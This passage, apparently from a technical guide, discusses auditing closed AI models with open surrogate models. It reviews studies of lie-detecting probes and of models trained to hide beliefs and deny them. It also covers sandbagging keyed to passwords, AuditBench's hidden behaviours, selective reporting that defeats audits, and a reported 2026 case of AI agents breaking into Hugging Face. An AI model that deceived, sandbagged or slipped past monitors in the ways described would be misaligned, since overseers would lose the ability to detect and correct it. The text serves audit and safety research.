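Researchers have also tested self-knowledge by training whole models to make the predictions. A model with privileged access has information about itself that outsiders cannot get from its text and behaviour, so it should predict itself better than another model trained on the same data. Any such advantage is a rough measure of what an auditor would miss by using a surrogate.

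#### Studies that found no advantage

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer MMLU questions correctly, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were 77.6 percent accurate and Qwen's 78.2 percent. With the answers included, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5 percent on MMLU against Llama's 78.3 percent.

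The first result is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama gets about 78 percent of the questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have been as accurate as both models. Accuracy on the full test set also has the agreement problem described above. The second result matters more for an audit, because a surrogate normally has the answer. It suggests that a surrogate's knowledge of the subject can help more than being the same model as the target, at least for predicting errors.

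*Would This Change Your Answer?* uses a task much closer to the fund's question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to ordinary prompts, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. They then trained models to predict whether an edit would have an effect. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

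To test for privileged access, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, then trained both again on as many examples about Llama. On roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new cases for each target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. This suggests that a surrogate trained on such experiments might predict which answers would change with the fund's report as well as the target itself could. But training the surrogate would first require thousands of experiments on the target.

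The same paper compared reading activations with reading text. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effect of edits on Gemma-3-27B from the transcript alone with an AUC of 0.814. With three tools that interpret Gemma's own activations, it scored 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812, so the tools added nothing even with direct access to the target. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never that one caused the other. Better tools might do more, but current results give no reason to expect a surrogate's activations to reveal the cause of an answer.

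The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another negative result. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

#### Studies that found an advantage

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found clear signs of privileged access. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether and how Qwen's answer would change without it. Qwen made completely correct predictions in 83.4 percent of cases and Llama in 58.1 percent. In another task, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a different input and trained both models to predict the effect on Qwen's output. Qwen was right in 64.0 percent of cases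 and Llama in 54.1 percent.

Their third task is useful for choosing a surrogate. They took vectors from inside Llama-3.1-8B, fed them to several models and trained each model to describe what the vectors represented. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the descriptions predicted where the vectors would be active.

| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B's activations | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
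| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pretrained map between the models | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |

The previous version of the target model did as well as the target itself, whereas a larger model from the same family did much worse, even with a map to translate the vectors. Li and colleagues also found that models gave better descriptions when their activations were more similar to the target's. This supports choosing a closely related model over a more capable one when the claim concerns internals. However, all the models in this task received vectors from the target, and an auditor of a closed model cannot supply those vectors.

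*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports an advantage for models explaining themselves. Their explanations helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Part of this advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that a model can draw on when it explains itself, but Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also had an advantage.

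Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of model families as Li and colleagues and are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it appears only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes less data in a narrow task with planted hints than in ordinary conversations. Because privileged access may exist for one label even if a study failed to find it for another, an auditor has to run the test on the label the audit needs.

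### Pass and fail criteria

The auditor should write down the criteria before opening the stand-in. In the table, "beats" means that a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in AUC lies above zero. The auditor computes this interval by resampling whole questions, as Kirin does, because answers to the same question are not independent. All scores come from held-out generators and domains.

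| Claim | Label | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report does not support the answer | Human judgement | The external probe beats the text encoder and the text judge | Either text baseline does as well |
| The target is likely to get this question wrong | Whether the target's answer is correct | The external probe beats both text baselines and scores above 0.5 on the disagreement subset | It scores 0.5 or less on that subset, or a text baseline does as well |
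| The target took the figure from memory | Whether the answer stays the same when the report changes | The self-probe works, and the external probe matches it on the disagreement subset | The self-probe leads, or does no better than guessing |

If a detector fails the first test, a text classifier would work just as well, and the MiniCheck comparison suggests this is true of the proxy detectors tested so far. The detector's alarms can still be right. The self-probe does not affect this decision.

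The auditor can repeat the second test on the real target, using the surrogate's answers to the same questions to define the disagreement subset. A probe that passes on the full set but drops to 0.5 on the subset can still help find difficult questions. It should not be used as evidence about a particular model's weaknesses.

For the third claim, the disagreement subset contains the cases where one model follows the changed report and the other does not. "Matches" needs a margin set in advance, such as 0.02 in AUC, and the whole confidence interval must fall within it. With 200 cases split evenly between the two labels, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, larger than most of the layer-averaged gaps that Ashuach and colleagues measured. With 2,000 cases, it is about 0.013. If the models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the auditor needs about 10,000 questions to get 2,000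 disagreements, and a margin of 0.02 may require more.

A stricter version of the third test uses two copies of the stand-in. The auditor fine-tunes one copy on newspaper articles that print the companies' figures and leaves the other unchanged. Both then answer questions with the reports in their input. The auditor keeps the questions that both copies answer in identical words, but for which only the fine-tuned copy still gives the old figure when the report changes. The surrogate reads the same text for both copies and gives them the same score, so its AUC on these pairs is exactly 0.5, while a self-probe's could be higher.

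If a surrogate passes the ordinary version of the test, its scores must therefore depend on clues in the text, such as the wording of the answer or how widely newspapers cover the company. The same clues may not work for the closed target. An auditor who can still query the target can test this by changing the report for a sample of its answers and checking whether the surrogate's scores predict which answers stay the same.

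## How surrogate readings mislead an audit

A surrogate that passes its tests on open models can still mislead the audit of a closed one. The auditor had the full input in those tests, but a closed model may process text that the auditor never sees.

### Text that the surrogate never received

The fund's auditor should check for five gaps before interpreting any score:

| What is missing | False conclusion | Sign | Remedy |
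|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The target ignored the report for no reason | The API counts more input tokens than the log contains | Get the fund's own prompt for that date; the provider's is usually out of reach |
| Hidden reasoning | The target stated a result without working it out | The API counts reasoning tokens | None; the auditor can only repeat the calculation |
| Tool results | The target invented a figure that a search returned | The answer mentions documents missing from the log | Log every result in full |
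| Which model answered | One model has another's faults | Responses name different models, if the API reports names | Score each model separately |
| Silent update | The current model has the old version's faults | A fixed set of questions starts to get different answers | Date every finding and repeat the set |

The token counts are an imperfect check, because a provider may leave its own instructions out of them.

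The last two gaps don't change the surrogate's scores, since the surrogate reads the same stored text whichever model wrote it. The error comes when the auditor uses the scores to make a claim about one model. Suppose a service sends 70 percent of questions to a model that gives unsupported answers 4 percent of the time, and the rest to a cheaper model that does so 20 percent of the time. The auditor would find an overall rate of 8.8 percent, which is not the rate for either model.

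Leaving an instruction out of a surrogate's input can make it impossible to detect what the auditor is looking for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on open models, including the Apollo probe, which is trained on pre-written factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. When the same statement follows both instructions, the model's vectors differ only because its attention heads carried information forward from the instruction. Without the instruction, a surrogate's vectors for the two cases would be identical, and no probe could do better than guessing.

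The target's activations may contain traces of an instruction that the auditor never saw. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four open models. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model to deceive, but the probes' text input omitted that prompt. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect the prompt's influence. The activations of a surrogate that never received the prompt would not contain that influence.

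A model's hidden reasoning can contain the only clear evidence of a lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. GPT-5.5 Pro judged the transcripts with the models' reasoning included and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the three detectors that used activations or token probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers removed answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Providers of closed models withhold this reasoning, and a surrogate can't reconstruct it from the answer.

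#### A false alarm from a missing document

A sample record that Tan and colleagues published, the one with the miscalculated growth in operating income, shows how easily part of a source can go missing. The answer divides −2,161 by 10,327, but the record prints only two sentences of the source, a heading and a line introducing some amounts, and neither contains those figures. The record also lists where each piece of the prompt falls: the two sentences end at character 348, and the prompt runs to character 3,465.

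Suppose that the missing 3,100 characters include a table with both figures, and that an auditor's log kept only the two printed sentences. The target could copy 10,327 from the table. Without the table, the surrogate might give the figure a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.7. The auditor would report that the target had invented the number, and would probably miss the real arithmetic error among the false alarms.

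The auditor could find the problem by comparing token counts. At roughly four characters per token, the target's prompt had about 870 tokens and the auditor's copy has about 110. The auditor should recover the missing passages and run the surrogate again. If the alarm disappears, the missing text caused it. If nobody kept the passages, the auditor should report that the answer could not be tested, not that it has no support.

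Even without token counts, an auditor can search the logged sources for the numbers in the answers. If most answers contain numbers that don't appear in the log, the log is probably incomplete.

### Different knowledge and shared mistakes

A surrogate can cause a false alarm when the target has information the surrogate lacks. Suppose the utility appointed a new chief executive in March 2026, and an analyst asks the fund's model who runs the company without uploading any documents. The target correctly names the new chief executive. The surrogate, gpt-oss-20b, has training data that end in June 2024, so it gives the old name a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.001. A detector of false statements that relies on these probabilities would flag the correct answer.

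The auditor can check whether the surrogate's outdated knowledge caused an alarm by asking the surrogate the same question. If it confidently gives a different answer about something that may have changed since its training, the alarm is weak evidence about the target. Adding a recent company announcement to the surrogate's input would fix the problem, but the score would then measure whether the announcement supports the answer.

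Mistakes that both models share are harder to find. Suppose several newspapers mistakenly used 2018 as the starting year and reported that the utility's emissions fell by 21 percent, and both models trained on these articles. When an analyst asks about emissions without uploading the report, the target answers "21 percent" and the surrogate also assigns that figure a high probability, so the detector doesn't flag the answer. A second surrogate trained on the same articles would probably miss the error too.

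Such misses could be common. Suppose a surrogate and its target each get 25 percent of questions wrong, and are both right or both wrong on 80 percent, roughly the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions. Then both are wrong on 15 percent of questions, and each is the only one wrong on another 10 percent. The surrogate would therefore also be wrong on 60 percent of the questions that the target gets wrong, compared with 25 percent if their errors were independent. In some of those cases the two models would give different wrong answers, and the difference could still alert the auditor.

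If the surrogate and the closed model make the same mistake, the surrogate's scores may not reveal it. The auditor therefore has to compare a sample of answers with the original documents, including some with low hallucination scores. If the sample includes only flagged answers, the auditor can count false alarms but not the errors the surrogate missed.

### Answers that the surrogate would have written differently

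A probe trained on one model's answers may react to another model's style. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports that earlier research on detecting falsehoods generally used responses written by people, not by the model being probed. That research shows that probes can work on text the model didn't write, but people's short factual statements are quite different from a closed model's answers about an annual report.

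Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo probe, which was trained on pre-written statements, and the Did-You-Lie probe, which was trained on the model's own conversations. In those conversations, the researchers followed each answer by asking the model whether it had lied, and the probe reads the activations where the model says yes or no. A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the answer. The table compares models prompted to lie with models the researchers trained to lie. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy, then the AUC.

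| Detector | Text used for training | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Pre-written statements | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | The model's own conversations | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's own conversations | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

On the models trained to lie, the Did-You-Lie probe had a higher balanced accuracy than Apollo but the same AUC. The two probes ranked lies above honest answers equally well, and the difference came from their alarm thresholds. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1 percent of a model's replies to ordinary instructions. A threshold that suits ordinary replies can miss nearly all the lies in an audit. For example, a detector that passes 99 percent of honest answers but catches only 5 percent of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

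When a system prompt, rather than training, was used to make the model hide the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Apollo probe was near chance. This is only modest evidence for training a probe on text that resembles the text it will process, because the two probes also differ in other ways. The follow-up question makes little sense for a surrogate, because it asks about lying in a message that the surrogate didn't write.

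Tan and colleagues trained a detector on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers, and it did about as well on GPT-4.1 mini's answers. Language models that judged the text did much worse on GPT-4.1 mini's answers than on Qwen3-0.6B's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, recall fell from 86 to 40 percent, and with GPT-5 it fell from 93 to 66 percent. Tan and colleagues suggest that judges overlook small errors in GPT-4.1 mini's answers because those answers sound more reasonable.

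The surrogate may be less sensitive to fluent writing than the judges are, but this detector flags so many answers that its recall will stay high on almost any text. The two tests also contained different answers and used partly different models to check the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

Formatting can also mislead a probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It uses a two-by-two set of prompts and rewritten versions to separate the test setting from the format. The probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. A surrogate probe trained on plain sentences might similarly react to the tables and bullet points in a closed model's answers.

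To check whether the probe is responding to style, an auditor can rewrite some of the target's answers in a plain style, without changing any facts, and see whether the scores change a lot. The best remedy is to train the probe on labelled answers from the target itself and test it on new documents, since signals can reverse direction on new data.

### Intentions that leave no trace in the answer

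One of Cooney and colleagues' models believes that the user is female. When the user asks about their gender, the model's reasoning states that it knows the answer and should deny knowing it, and the model then writes that it has no such information. An honest model without the belief could write the same answer, and a surrogate would then compute the same activations for both.

A surrogate can respond to suspicious wording. If an answer contains an emphatic claim that the writer would never hide anything, the surrogate may represent it as evasive, because its training data contain many examples of evasive people who talk like that. The auditor could therefore accuse an honest model of deception because it writes awkwardly, and report no sign of deception in a deceptive model that writes well.

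*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard it is to find sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during a test, even with access to the model's own activations. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. It also gave models harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. It could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but could not train the models.

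The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. Probes on the models' own activations did better, indicating deception in one sandbagging model on many tests. But they also raised false alarms because of habits such as double negatives. A surrogate reading the same transcripts would still process the double negatives, but it would lack the internal state that made the successful probe readings possible.

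The same problem arises with implanted triggers. The surrogate processes the password as an odd string of characters, because only the target was trained to give better answers when a prompt contains it. The text may give no sign of the trigger either, so the auditor needs to run experiments on the target. In the game's second phase, the blue team could train the models, and training on a single correct demonstration of a test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But this sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly.

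In *I've Decided to Leak* (2025), linear probes on a model's hidden states predicted whether it was likely to reveal its system prompt, with AUCs of at least 0.90, before it had produced any tokens. An auditor could run a surrogate on the same prompt, but a probe trained on the surrogate's behaviour would predict whether the surrogate, rather than the closed model, would reveal it.

The most relevant method for the fund is a linear probe that Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained to predict whether an answer relied mainly on the prompt or on the model's internal knowledge. They report that it does this reliably. But the probe uses the hidden states of the model that gave the answer, so running it on a surrogate would show only how the surrogate handled "18 percent".

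### What access to the target added

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective related to exploiting flaws in its reward system. In a blind audit, they asked four teams with different levels of access to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team with only API access did not. This is evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the training data could also have revealed the objective. The audit also involved only one model and four teams.

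Goyal and colleagues measured the contribution of activations more directly in their experiments on lies. They gave probes the text of the conversation, then added token probabilities and finally hidden states, starting with the layer nearest the output. Adding that layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given hidden states from one layer and trained on 100 examples reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 that probes without hidden states reached with 3,000 examples.

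However, the text baseline in this study was weak because it used compressed word-piece counts, which contain little information about word order or meaning. A good text encoder or a surrogate might therefore close part of the gap. The benefit of hidden states also depended on the model, with full access adding 0.21 on Mistral and only 0.08 on Gemma.

Even probes on the target's own activations were poor at detecting unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most training data, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training and 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47. An auditor should not assume that a surrogate will detect unfamiliar lies any better.

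In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest counterexample to the claim that internal access helps an audit. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny having it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with different sets of tools and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent guessed correctly at least once in 35.5 percent of runs.

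The best results came from black-box tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. They lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models that had received the stronger training.

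The activation tools' usefulness varied by case. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a model that describes activations in words, but with either of two black-box tools, it did so in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the activation tools helped. Having the model write messages from imaginary users exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

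These results are compatible with those of the sandbagging game, because many of the AuditBench behaviours appear in conversation once the agent asks about the right topic, whereas the sandbagging models imitated the answers of a weaker model. The agent also used some tools poorly, so a better investigator might learn more from the activations.

Neither result supports using a surrogate to find hidden behaviour. The activation tools read the target's own activations and the black-box tools made the target write new text, but a surrogate that reads stored answers does neither. The fund's auditor would do better to spend the time asking the target varied questions, although some of the successful tools need control over the input format, which a commercial chat API may not provide.

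### Changing the surrogate's activations

Researchers can test what causes a model's answer by changing its activations and observing the effect. Suppose the fund's auditor disables an attention head in the surrogate, and the surrogate's probability of "18" drops from 0.60 to 0.10. The head mattered to the surrogate on that input, but the target may not have a similar head and may not have needed page 40.

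Tan and colleagues recognise part of this limit. They would like to steer a model towards truthful answers as it writes, but they call their proxy framework insufficient because steering requires changing the model's activations in real time. Testing a causal explanation of the target's answer requires the same access.

The paper's experiments also don't establish its claim that hallucinations arise when later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge. They found that scores from those layers correlate with hallucination labels in Qwen3-0.6B. That correlation alone would not show what causes hallucinations even in Qwen3-0.6B, and the experiments didn't examine GPT-4.1 mini's layers.

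Changing activations can mislead investigators even when they have the right model. One AuditBench tool added a vector meant to make the target more honest. The altered models' output often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent succeeded 22.3 percent of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5 percent with ordinary chat.

When a finding contains words such as "caused", "used" or "relied on", an auditor can spot this error by checking which model the experiment changed. If the experiment changed only the surrogate, the finding should name the surrogate. To test what the target relied on, the auditor can change the report in the target's input and ask the question again.

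### Letting the audited company choose the reading

A provider or client that wants a clean result could try several surrogates and report the one with the fewest alarms. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that someone could similarly build a simple model that closely imitates an unfair decision system but appears fairer, and then present it as an explanation of that system. Many simple models can imitate a system about equally well, so whoever chooses among them can manipulate the result.

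Surrogate readings allow the same kind of choice. The company can select the model, layer, classifier and threshold, and the target's answers may not show which combination is right. Suppose a system that should fail the audit has a 5 percent chance of passing with any one combination. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 combinations would pass it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

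Results from different layers and surrogates are usually correlated, so the real chance would be lower. But a company can learn which combinations tend to give low scores and choose those.

Activations are in one respect easier to misuse than the simple models that Aïvodji and colleagues studied, because an auditor can compare a simple model's decisions with those of the original system but cannot compare a surrogate's activations with those of a closed target. But their result does not show that a company can find an open model whose activations will hide any particular fault. When the claim is only that a report supports an answer, people can also check it by reading the report.

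Thresholds deserve particular attention because an honest mistake in setting one can change the result. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which the Apollo probe was reported to catch at least 96 percent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They found an error in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

Goyal and colleagues trained each probe 64 times, and their contour plots show the run with the best test score. That is reasonable for estimating what a given level of access could achieve, but in an audit, choosing the best run on the test data would make the detector look more reliable than it is.

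The company may also choose what evidence the auditor gets. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that secretly replaced a classifier's response to one input with its response to another. A probe given only the classifier's decision could not detect the replacement (AUC about 0.50). Adding the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The classifiers were small and had only five inputs, so the numbers may not apply to language models. But a surrogate would provide none of these internal signals, so an auditor using one could detect a replaced answer only if it didn't fit the question.

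Companies already set the terms of some audits. Goyal and colleagues describe the external investigation of how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

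Readers should be suspicious of a report that gives results for one surrogate and one layer without explaining the choice. To prevent selective reporting, the auditor should fix the surrogate, layer and threshold in advance, as in the test on open models. The auditor should also collect the company's answers independently and publish the results of every combination tried. A second auditor can then repeat the analysis with another surrogate.

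### Disclosing that the activations came from a surrogate

A proxy replaces the generator's internal signal with another model's, so Belikova and Rykov say researchers should report the substitution explicitly and not treat it as equivalent to access to the generator.

Their survey also classifies detectors by whether they are "transferable", which means only that the method can run on a separate model. It lists probes on hidden states and attention as transferable, along with methods that measure the geometry of activations. It lists as non-transferable the methods that rely on the generator's token probabilities, the variation between its answers or its own confidence.

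The rule has practical consequences for the wording of an audit. The fund's auditor might be tempted to write:

> Analysis of the model's internal activations confirmed that it took the 18 percent figure from the annual report.

A correct version would be longer:

> We could not access the closed model's activations. We ran an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the logged question, six report passages and answer. Its score was below the alarm threshold we had set using separate labelled answers, which suggests that the passages support the 18 percent figure. This does not show whether the closed model took the figure from them. We did not have the provider's system prompt or the closed model's full reasoning.
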